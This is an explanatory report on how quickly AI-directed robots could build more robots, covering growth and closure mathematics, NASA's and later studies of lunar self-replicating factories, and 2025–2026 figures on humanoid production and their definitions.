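# How fast robots could build more robots: the growth of an automated physical workforce and the delays that limit it

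## Why a workforce that can be manufactured grows differently

A robot, in the broad sense, is any machine that does physical work under computer control, such as a welding arm, a driverless lorry, a crane or a humanoid. People still do much of the work of making robots, including mining the ore, building the factories and keeping the production lines running. If machines directed by AI could do all of that work, each generation of robots could build a larger next generation, and the physical workforce would grow like savings earning compound interest. Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, named this process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

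At present, the number of robots grows because firms buy them, and how many they buy depends on what they can sell and whom they can hire. Having more robots does not by itself produce more robots. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association that counts robots every year, puts the stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. The federation's president told reporters that this was more than twice the number seven years before, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita in *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026).

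### Why machines do not compound today

Economists call the machines, buildings, vehicles, power plants and other equipment people use to make goods productive capital. A country can use part of this year's steel and machinery to build next year's steelworks, so capital can grow out of what it produces, but the supply of workers does not grow that way. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek (2023) make this difference central to their account, in which the scarcer of capital and labour holds output back.

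In a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists, an eleventh lathe adds almost nothing because nobody is free to run it. Real economies are less rigid, and firms can often give each worker better equipment, but each additional machine per worker adds less than the one before. Eventually all of a country's investment goes to replacing what wears out, and its capital stock stops growing. Rich countries have avoided this by using new technology to make each worker more productive, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution according to Trammell and Korinek.

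Binder (2026) observes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. He attributes this low rate of investment to the scarcity of workers. Because "you cannot manufacture new workers", extra factories would have no staff. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but people also consume because they want to, and they would still want to in an economy full of robots.

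Robot factories themselves need relatively few people. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 workers to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. A large industrial country could find that many. Workers would run short if it tried to expand everything that supplies the robot factories as well (the mines, smelters, machine shops and power stations), first tenfold and then a hundredfold.

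For most of the last 10,000 years, a rise in output led to a rise in population, as Davidson points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Labour therefore accumulated much as capital does, and growth sped up over the long run. This link broke in the late 19th century with the demographic transition, when families became smaller as countries grew richer. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes land as the critical bottleneck before industry, and human labour as the input that could be reproduced. A workforce that grows with output therefore has a precedent, but that precedent also suggests that a shortage of some other input could limit growth.

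### What full automation would change

Full automation here means that machines can do every task needed to produce and maintain machines, without human labour. This is a narrower condition than the automation of all work. Binder argues that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters makes no difference to how fast an industrial economy can expand, because running a steel mill does not require their work. Similarly, in Trammell and Korinek's models, capital can grow rapidly on its own if machines can replace people in making capital goods, even while the production of consumer goods still depends on human workers.

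The simplest version of their mathematics treats machines and workers as perfect substitutes. Output is then

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, and B the output of one worker. A is the output of one machine, which in this setting has a concrete meaning: how many machines a machine can build per year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share d of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

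g = sA − d.

Suppose a machine can build one machine a year, the economy reinvests 80% of output, and 10% of machines wear out annually. Then g is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per year, and the stock doubles in about a year. If the economy reinvests only 20%, g falls to 0.1 and doubling takes seven years. The formula for g contains neither L nor K, so growth does not slow as machines become plentiful relative to people, and it can continue without new inventions.

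An AI-run robot therefore fits both of the categories that economists usually keep apart, labour and capital. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) call this artificial labour, because it does a worker's tasks but an owner can accumulate it like capital. They distinguish the technical ability of machines to reproduce from the ability of that process to finance itself. While automation is incomplete, part of the money for new machines may come from the savings of human workers, and automation can shrink the wages from which those savings come. The process becomes financially independent only when the owners of machines save enough to cover the whole investment. Edhan and Hellman assume fixed saving habits for each kind of income, so they cannot determine from their model when that would happen. The model does show that a lack of finance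 could delay growth even after robots are able to build more robots.

The single number A also leaves out much of the engineering. Davidson and Hadshar expect an array of machines spread over many factories, each making parts for other machines. Together the machines could reproduce the whole array, but none could reproduce itself alone, so they warn against picturing a "self-replicating robot" as a machine that assembles its own twin. Many early machines might be humanoid, since most existing equipment suits the human body, but later designs could take other forms.

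*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first instalment of Binder's longer calculation, traces the supply chain behind a factory. Steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity. Machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics, and a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. Rzeczpospolita reports that the Chinese firm UBTech has opened a plant where humanoids assemble humanoids, which automates a late step in such a chain. How fast the production network can grow without outside help depends on its closure, the share of its parts, materials and work that it supplies itself.

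### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate g is the continuous rate of increase per year. A stock that starts at N₀ and grows at a constant rate reaches N₀e^(gt) after t years. Setting this equal to 2N₀ gives the doubling time, the time in which the stock of robots or of productive capital doubles:

doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / g.

A continuous rate of 0.69 per year thus doubles the stock in one year. Annual percentages must first be converted to continuous rates, because they leave out the compounding within the year. The 9% rise in industrial robots in 2025 corresponds to a continuous rate of ln 1.09, or 0.086, and a doubling time of about eight years.

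Suppose there are 100,000 capable robots and the goal is 1 billion. The starting figure is the right order of magnitude for humanoids, since Davidson and Hadshar put the number ever produced at fewer than 100,000 when they wrote. The target equals a sizeable fraction of the billions of people who do physical work. Reaching it requires the stock to grow 10,000-fold, which takes about 13.3 doublings (2^13.3 ≈ 10,000).

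| Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Time from 100,000 to 1 billion robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.39 | about 7 years |
| 1 year | 0.69 | about 13 years |
| 3 years | 0.23 | about 40 years |
| 8 years (industrial robots in 2025) | 0.086 | about 107 years |

The size of the starting stock matters less than the doubling time. Starting with a million robots instead of 100,000 saves 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years at a one-year doubling time. Halving the doubling time to six months saves more than six and a half years. Most of the robots also arrive late. If 100,000 robots double every year, the stock after ten years is only about 100 million, a tenth of the target, with little more than three years to go.

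All of this assumes a constant growth rate, but better technology would raise it. Davidson and Hadshar note that if robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. This corresponds to a higher A in the formula above, and if A keeps rising, growth becomes faster than exponential.

### From directed workers to autonomous factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone's camera and advising them in real time, and reorganise the firms that employ them. In the second, robots and other machines replace the human workers, and fully autonomous factories build more such factories. In the third, nanotechnology, atomic-scale machines build larger structures and could copy themselves quickly because small things take less time to make. In the podcast conversation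 *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill keep the same order and call the last stage atomically precise manufacturing.

The first stage raises output only once, and compounding begins with the second. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the first stage raises output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. They base the first two factors on the current gap between average and top performers. Advice alone is unlikely to close that gap, since top firms often have better equipment too, and they lower their estimate for firms to account for this. They describe their work as a rough research note.

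They also argue that this growth would start later and run more slowly than the corresponding growth in AI software, where AI systems help make better AI systems. It would start later because physical tasks are harder to automate. They are more varied than AI research tasks, records of how people do them are scarcer and more expensive to collect, and they involve real-world frictions that virtual tasks avoid.

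A robot workforce would grow more slowly than AI, first, because robots improve more slowly. On Davidson and Hadshar's figures, the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. These gains multiply, so together they imply a doubling in about eight months. They think robot technology takes between one and four years to double, which is slower even at the fast end of that range.

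The other reason is the time each cycle of the loop takes. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid design would need years to produce millions of robots. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, because it would still hold if robots suddenly improved.

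Binder finds the claim about the start less convincing. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and physical prediction, and so could operate machinery. He adds that people have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that the missing part has been control rather than hardware. At the other extreme, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a worked example in which computers take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The paper is named partly for the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and grasping, are often hard for machines.

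The model's 80-year gap follows from assuming that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that the supply of computation grows by 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would be about 23 years. The example shows that a long gap is possible, but it is of little use as a forecast.

### Start date, build-up and steady growth

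Arguments about the speed of an industrial explosion often conflate three questions: when full automation arrives, how long the build-up from today's economy takes, and how fast growth is once it is under way. If capable robots arrive five years later, the growth that follows is also delayed by five years, but its rate doesn't change. If the doubling time is two years instead of one, growing from 100,000 robots to 1 billion takes 13 years longer.

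A fast-growing sector adds little to an economy's growth while it is small. If automated factories make up 1% of an economy and double their output every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year, total output rises by only about 3% in the first year. The automated part takes nearly seven years to match the rest, and by then the whole economy is growing at about 50% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how automated factories speed up the growth of the whole physical economy as their share of it rises. A real build-up is harder than this example suggests, because today's industry produces too few of the machines that make other machines.

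Most estimates take the arrival of full automation as given and calculate the speed of the build-up and the steady growth rate. Binder acknowledges this, saying that full automation might come in 2030 or 2050 and that nobody knows which. On that assumption, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* computes a steady growth rate that doubles the economy in about a year, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that the first doubling of energy output during the build-up would take about four years and the second roughly half as long. Denain and Rivière likewise assume a leap in what robots can do, but they keep human engineers and factory workers in charge of production and mostly set aside robots that build robots. Their figures therefore describe an early part of the build-up and don't cover steady growth.

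The assumption of full automation accounts for much of the disagreement with economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. *Part 1* argues that their forecasts in effect predict that full automation will not happen, a prediction that "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics." Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities, but they add one reason to expect full automation eventually. If a machine that can do all the work can be built at a fixed cost, however high, and wages keep rising, building it will eventually be profitable even if robots don't get cheaper.

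The length of the build-up also depends somewhat on when AI becomes able to run every machine. *Part 2* starts its calculation from the present American economy, but investors will probably have moved much production towards robots and capital goods before AI reaches that point. A later start would therefore mean a shorter build-up.

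## What robots would have to make for themselves, and what they make now

A factory in which robots assemble robots may still buy its motors, chips and steel, and rely on people to repair its machines. It then cannot keep doubling its output unless its supplies and repair crews double too. How long it can keep doubling therefore depends on its closure, which is how much of its parts, materials and repairs it provides for itself. The most detailed studies of closure concern industry on the Moon, where every imported kilogram is expensive. Designers of a lunar factory have to choose a seed, the first set of machines, which would build the rest, and then work out what those machines would need to make more of themselves.

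### What a system has to supply

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports on a NASA-sponsored summer study in 1980, in which one team designed a lunar factory that could build copies of itself. The team imagined taking every machine in a factory apart and checking whether the factory could make each part. If it cannot make ball bearings, for example, adding a grinding machine fills that gap, but the grinding machine has parts of its own. Some of these, such as its motor, are already on the list of parts to check, but others, such as its abrasive wheels, are new and may require more machines.

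Whether the list ever ends depends on how many new parts each existing part brings with it on average. If that number is r, a list of n parts grows to

n + rn + r²n + … = n / (1 − r),

provided r is less than 1. A list of 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 if r were 0.5 and to 10,000 if r were 0.9. If r were 1 or more, the list would never end. Present-day industry shows that it can end, because the machines that make all other machines are themselves among the machines that industry makes. Nobody in the study knew how small such a set could be. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. One bearing grinder puts bearings on the list of things the factory can produce, but the whole system may still wait for bearings.

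For materials, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of finished machinery. For a single element this extraction ratio is

R = (share of the element in the product) / (share in the soil × extraction efficiency).

Iron makes up 13.2% of the lunar soil in their data, and copper only 14.4 parts per million. At the 93% efficiency they assume, making a machine that is half iron and 1% copper takes about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the iron, and about 750 kg to supply the copper. Designers can avoid much of this by choosing other materials, such as the lunar factory's aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

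Freitas and Gilbreath found that a factory built from 18 elements could supply all its own materials with 45 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of product. With the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, it would need almost 3,000 kg. In both cases, 14 kg or less was enough to supply 90% of its materials. These ratios don't apply on Earth, where ore deposits contain far more copper than lunar soil does, but a robot made from fewer materials is probably still easier for other robots to copy.

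A growing system also has to build power plants for its copies. In the lunar design, solar panels account for about 22 of the seed's roughly 100 tonnes, so a large part of each round of copying goes into energy supply.

The remaining requirement is the work of scheduling production, moving goods, inspecting parts and repairing machines. Freitas and Gilbreath treat control as a separate kind of closure and note that operators on Earth could provide it remotely. The machinery would then copy itself, but the system would still depend on people. Industry on Earth as a whole already makes its own parts, materials and energy, so human labor is the only thing full automation would need to replace. A single factory or company, by contrast, usually buys most of what it uses.

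### How partial closure limits growth

Suppose each copy of a system uses a quantity m of some input every year, and the outside world can supply a fixed quantity F. If the system makes none of this input itself, the supply supports F/m copies. If it makes a share c, each copy takes only (1 − c)m from outside, and the supply supports

N = F / ((1 − c)m)

copies, which is 1/(1 − c) times as many. At c = 0.5 the factor is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, at 0.95 it is 20 and at 0.99 it is 100. The limit disappears only at c = 1.

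Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, so a system that doubles every year would reach the limit in a little over four years. Binder applies the same arithmetic to labour. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because the workers that machines replace can move to the remaining tasks. He thinks people will probably have found ways to automate those tasks by then.

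The limit works slightly differently for parts that go into new machines. A fixed yearly supply of chips caps how many robots a system can build each year, so the stock of robots stops compounding and grows by the same number each year. It stops growing once every new robot replaces a worn-out one. If the system makes a share c of the chips itself, yearly output and the final stock both rise by a factor of 1/(1 − c).

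A single figure for closure can be misleading, because a surplus of one input rarely makes up for a shortage of another. A system that makes 99% of its robots by weight but none of their chips has a closure of 0.99 for mass and zero for chips, and it can build only as many robots as its chip supply allows. Freitas and Gilbreath measure outside supply mainly by mass, which makes sense when the main cost is a rocket launch. On Earth, the supply of the scarcest part is usually a better guide to how many robots the system can build.

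The limit also changes over time. If outside supply grows by 10% a year and closure stays the same, the system eventually grows by 10% a year too, however fast its robots work. If closure improves, each halving of the gap between closure and 100% allows one more doubling. A system with a fixed outside supply could keep doubling every year if its closure rose from 90% to 95% in one year, to 97.5% in the next, and so on. Each step is probably harder than the one before, since engineers would tend to automate the easy parts first.

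### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

The NASA team's factory was to be a disc 120 metres across, growing outwards. Paving robots would melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor, and mining robots would bring soil to chemical plants at the edge. Other machines would cast metal and basalt, finish the parts with lasers and assemble them into new equipment under a roof of solar cells. A separate paper covered chip-making.

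Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that equipment able to make 100 tonnes of its own components per working year would weigh between 63 and 146 tonnes. At that rate, it would take about 0.6 to 1.5 working years to copy itself. This supports their main figures of a 100-tonne seed and one year per copy, but they had chosen both in advance. The 100-tonne mass lay between earlier estimates for other designs and was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. They call their numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

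Energy is the weakest point in the estimate. The nominal figure for the seed is 1.7 megawatts, but the range for the factory's power needs is 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because the team was unsure about chemical processing. If the true need were near the top of the range, the solar roof would have to be several times larger, and each copy would take longer to build.

Freitas and Gilbreath also calculate how the factory would grow. After a year of setting up, each factory builds one copy per working year, so there are 512 factories after ten working years. Growth is faster if all existing factories build each new copy together. The first copy then takes half a year, the next takes a third of a year, and so on, and the time to reach N factories is

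T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For large N this sum is close to ln N + 0.58, so the number of factories grows at a continuous rate of 1 per working year instead of 0.69. After ten working years there are 12,367 factories, which produce more than 1.2 million tonnes a year. The machines are no more productive than before. Growth is faster only because each new factory starts work as soon as it is ready, whereas separate builders would each have a half-finished copy standing idle.

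A working year equals two calendar years in their table, presumably because the solar-powered factory would stop during the lunar night. The doubling time is therefore two calendar years without cooperation and about 1.4 with it.

The team did not expect the factory to be completely independent at first. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure was attainable in particular applications that did not involve self-copying. The rest was light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which engineers called vitamin parts. By the formula above, a fixed shipment of these parts would support 10 to 25 times as much industry as the same shipment of finished machines. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that importing the last 5% to 10% may be cheaper than making it. That is reasonable for a factory that stays the same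 size, but a growing factory would have to double its imports each time it doubled in size.

### Growing from a smaller seed

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) begins with machines too simple to copy themselves. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly. These would use poor alloys to build cruder machines that are 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. Each later generation would improve on the one before.

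The table shows the machines of each generation. Its last column gives 1/(1 − c), where c is the share of electronics that the industry makes on the Moon.

| Generation | Weight relative to imported machines | Electronics made on the Moon | What still comes from Earth | Growth limit with fixed electronics imports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | none | complete machines | none beyond imports |
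| 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 | at most crude components | boxes of electronics | close to 1× |
| 3 | 1.5 | 90% | chips | 10× |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | chips | 20× |
| 5 | 1 | 99% | a few electronic parts | 100× |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | nothing | no limit |

Metzger and colleagues set the percentages as targets for their spreadsheet model and did not derive them from the design of a chip factory. They suggest slowing the industry's growth if it misses the targets. In one version of the model, the industry on the Moon never makes its own chips, so the mass that Earth has to send grows exponentially. They conclude that even tiny chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades, so the industry would need its own lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips.

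How long the machines take to copy themselves depends mainly on their weight divided by the rate at which they make parts. In the basic version, each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, so eight make 4 kg. Running 70% of the time, they need a little under four months to produce 7.7 tonnes of parts, and more than nine months for a second generation that weighs 2.5 times as much. When Metzger and colleagues wrote, commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At that rate, a generation might have to work for up to ten years to build the next one. Metzger and colleagues argue that casting most parts in moulds would easily raise the rate to 1 kg an hour, but they did not build such a system.

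Metzger and colleagues show that an industry can import less from Earth if it grows more slowly. With generations two years apart and the printers running at full speed, Earth sends 41 tonnes in total, and the industry ends with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. At half speed, Earth sends 12 tonnes, because the industry stays small until it can make its own electronics, but it ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. They estimate that the slower pace delays the benefits by about eight years.

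If each assembly job takes three times as much robot labour, either the imports rise to about 83 tonnes, because Earth has to supply more of the early robots, or the build-up takes another six to eight years. Human operators on Earth would control the first robots despite a delay of about 2.5 seconds, and each generation of robots would be more autonomous. The model leaves out the cost of those operators and of developing the technology.

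The slower version of the lunar industry levels off for a time at around 100 tonnes of equipment, close to the weight of NASA's seed. Metzger and colleagues take this as agreement about the scale at which such an industry becomes nearly self-supporting. The agreement is weak evidence, because neither study includes a detailed parts list for a complete chip industry. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, proposes a similar compromise, in which a 10-tonne seed grows to 100 tonnes before it starts copying itself.

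*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a system that includes people and imports its most complicated machinery. Shubov points out that most industrial machines produce their own weight in product within a few days, but a whole factory takes much longer because each piece of metal passes through many machines before it becomes part of another machine. He notes that nobody had yet built a self-replicating factory, and that one might need technologies from later centuries.

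### What today's robot factories make

Companies have long advertised robots that make robots. In 1980 the Japanese firm Fanuc announced a plant where robots would build other robots with almost no human help, according to Freitas and Zachary (1981). Fanuc planned to produce about $70 million worth of equipment in the first year with 100 supervisory staff. It expected to reach $300 million within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary machine factory with the same output. Plans like this did not lead to compounding growth. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by only 9% in 2025, partly because a plant with few workers still depends on its suppliers and customers.

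The most prominent example from 2026 is UBTech's plant in the Chinese city of Liuzhou, which makes humanoids for industrial use. The 14,000-square-metre plant started production on 12 September, according to *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), a report by the Chinese motor-trade publication Gasgoo. UBTech's humanoids work there alongside human staff, unstacking, palletising, loading and carrying goods. The plant also has robot arms, transport vehicles and rotating workbenches, and a software system schedules production and tracks parts.

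Moving boxes between workstations is useful work that people still do in many automated factories, because a fixed robot arm cannot fetch its own parts. The report does not list fine assembly of joints, hands or wiring among the humanoids' tasks, or give the number of people on the line. It also does not identify who makes the motors, the chips or the reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong motion of a joint. The plant's closure could therefore be very low even if its robots took over every job inside the building.

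UBTech says its new plant can make 10,000 humanoids a year, at a pace of one every ten minutes. These figures are consistent if the line runs roughly one shift a day, since 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours. Running around the clock, the line would make more than 50,000 a year. Both figures describe what the line should be able to do, and it had been open for only three days when Gasgoo published its report. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, less than a fifth of the new plant's stated capacity for six months. The capacity, pace and sales figures all come from the company, and Gasgoo's report includes no independent measurement of what the robots do.

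Leju, another Chinese manufacturer, says its production line in Foshan automates 92% of key processes. With 0.92 in the formula, the same staff could run 12.5 times as much production, but only if the other 8% of processes originally took 8% of the labour. The steps that are hardest to automate may well be the slowest, so their share could have been larger. The 92% figure covers only Leju's own line, not the factories that supply it.

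Neither company's claims establish how well a robot works compared with a person. A comparison would require at least the time each task takes, the share of attempts that fail and the hours between repairs, and Gasgoo gives none of these for Liuzhou. As evidence of dexterity, Binder points to systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These jobs involve soft or awkward objects that older industrial robots could not handle. He does not compare the systems' speed or error rate with a human worker's, so the examples do not show whether robots can do such jobs economically.

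### Does capable AI bring capable robots with it?

Binder expects that an AI that can do every remote job could also control robots, because he thinks poor control has limited robots more than poor bodies have. Industrial arms have been more precise and powerful than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Similar machines controlled by people can handle radioactive material, build structures underwater and perform surgery.

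He also doubts that robots need anything as good as a human hand. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factories need dexterity today because people designed them for workers with hands. In a plant designed for robots, a drill could be built into a robot's arm, so nothing would need to grip a handle or pull a trigger.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how far this argument goes. Cotra works at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. They discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves and the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on without any human labour (complete closure, in this report's terms). Cotra thinks this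 will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Cotra agrees with Binder that robots are probably limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. Lee accepts that AI might be clever enough within ten years but expects the hardware to take longer. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to a fragile object. Clara Collier, the moderator, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, which would leave AI without the data to learn from. She adds that others reply that robots could use different sensors, much as driverless cars add lidar and radar to their cameras.

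The evidence from remote control supports Binder's claim that a machine with a competent operator can do skilled physical work, but it leaves open whether today's robot bodies are nearly as fast and cheap as workers. He acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. If the bodies were that fast and cheap, companies would have a strong incentive to let people in low-wage countries operate them in high-wage factories. This is not already common, which suggests that the bodies, the controls or the connection still fall well short. A capable AI on site would solve the problems with controls and connection, but it would not by itself make a gripper faster or a motor last longer.

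Durability may be the more serious of Lee's objections. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. His numbers are only illustrative, but durability matters because it affects d, the share of machines that wear out each year, in the previous section's growth formula, g = sA − d. Suppose again that a machine can build one machine a year and the economy reinvests 80% of output.

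| Average life of a machine | Share wearing out per year (d) | Growth rate per year (g) | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1 year |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| 15 months | 0.80 | 0 | no growth |
| 1 year | 1.00 | −0.20 | the stock shrinks |

Repairs have a similar effect even if they always succeed. If every robot breaks down after seven days of work and another robot needs a full day to fix it, repairs take up one-seventh of all robot labour. If robots do the repairs, the system would need no outside labour for them, but it would still need spare parts, which the robots would have to make or get from outside.

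More intelligent AI could help by designing sturdier joints or by predicting failures, but engineers would still need time to find out whether a new joint lasts. A 10,000-hour test takes almost 14 months, although they can shorten it by running the joint under heavier loads or by testing many joints at once. Lee's own examples also suggest that it is hard to predict when the last improvements in reliability will come. He says that Waymo's driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, and that it proved very difficult to predict when it would reach 99.99%. He also says that sidewalk delivery robots worked well six years before the conversation but had still not spread everywhere.

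Cotra asks what would follow if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee replies that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts, but that it is harder to predict how long it will take to make the robots easy to repair. So they disagree more about whether anyone has a good robot yet than about how quickly companies could scale one up.

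Lee also argues that some of the necessary knowledge has never been written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because the thousands of specialists who know which settings each machine needs would be gone. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories than for their many obscure suppliers, because far fewer companies have a reason to record how a small firm makes one type of valve or seal. For those parts, she relies on robots becoming general enough to work out how to make them.

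Even with very high closure, it would be difficult to have people where the remaining human work is needed. Lee thinks robots could do 99% of many jobs with a person on hand for the last 1%. By the formula, the same workforce could then support 100 times as much production. But Lee points out that when a robot gets stuck at a mine in Chile, someone needs to be there, and people elsewhere can fill in only if they can control the machine remotely.

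## How many robots today's industry could build

Until robots can do most of the work of building robots, people will have to staff the factories, and output will depend on how quickly those factories and their suppliers can expand. Denain and Rivière estimate this from how fast robot production has been growing and how fast other industries grew when demand suddenly rose. They also estimate it by working out which parts and buildings would run short.

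### Production in 2025 and 2026

The table gives their estimates for five types of robot. The doubling times are for yearly production, not the number of robots in use. The last column converts them into the factor by which production grows in a year.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Growth factor per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
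| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | 1.09 |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 1.29 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 1.22 |

If the humanoid trend continued, manufacturers would be making about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière give this projection little weight. A company can go from making a few hundred robots to a few thousand by adding workbenches and technicians, but going from 500,000 to a million means finding many new suppliers. Most customers have also wanted humanoids for research or publicity, because the robots can't yet do much useful work, so current demand is a poor guide to what factories or builders would order. Still, companies have invested little so far in automated humanoid production lines, so production could still grow quickly if the robots become useful. The quadruped trend is more reliable, since customers already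 use these robots for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers have cut prices to about $1,600 for the cheapest models.

Humanoid production stayed close to its trend in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and expected more than 50,000 for the full year. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports the firm's later counts of more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Growth from 16,000 in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 would mean a doubling about every seven months.

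Few of these robots work in industry. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026: 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, 19% to guiding visitors, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids. ITHome quotes a Counterpoint analyst who says even these uses are still at the proof-of-concept stage. In April, IDC (2026), another research firm, estimated that shows, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments.

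Smart Analytics Global, a rival firm, counted 19,100 humanoids in the same half-year and classed over 70% of them as industrial or commercial, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The apparent disagreement with Counterpoint probably arises because "commercial" includes entertainment and guiding. Counterpoint's shares for those two uses plus manufacturing and logistics also add up to about 70%.

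### What counts as a robot

Counts of the humanoids sold in 2025 range from 7,000 to about 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Denain and Rivière's figure, while Fortune (2026) cites more than 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), Chinese companies shipped 14,400, about eight in ten of the world total, which would make that total about 18,000. The figure of 7,000 comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

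The federation's number is low because it covers only humanoids taller than 140 cm that suppliers sell for professional work other than research and entertainment. That probably excludes many of the small models, such as Unitree's G1, that shows and laboratories mainly use, according to Counterpoint. The federation counts humanoids without legs, as The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) explains, but Unitree objects to counting the wheeled humanoids of its rival AgiBot, El Diario Web reports. The bank Morgan Stanley excludes prototypes, trial units and robots that manufacturers keep for themselves, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026).

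None of these figures is a count of working robots. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told reporters that research institutions or companies collecting data for AI had bought many of the 7,000, and that carmakers were trying out only single- or double-digit numbers in their plants. The choice of definition matters less for production forecasts than the growth rate does, because going from 7,000 to 16,000 takes a little over one doubling, or about nine months of growth at the 2026 pace.

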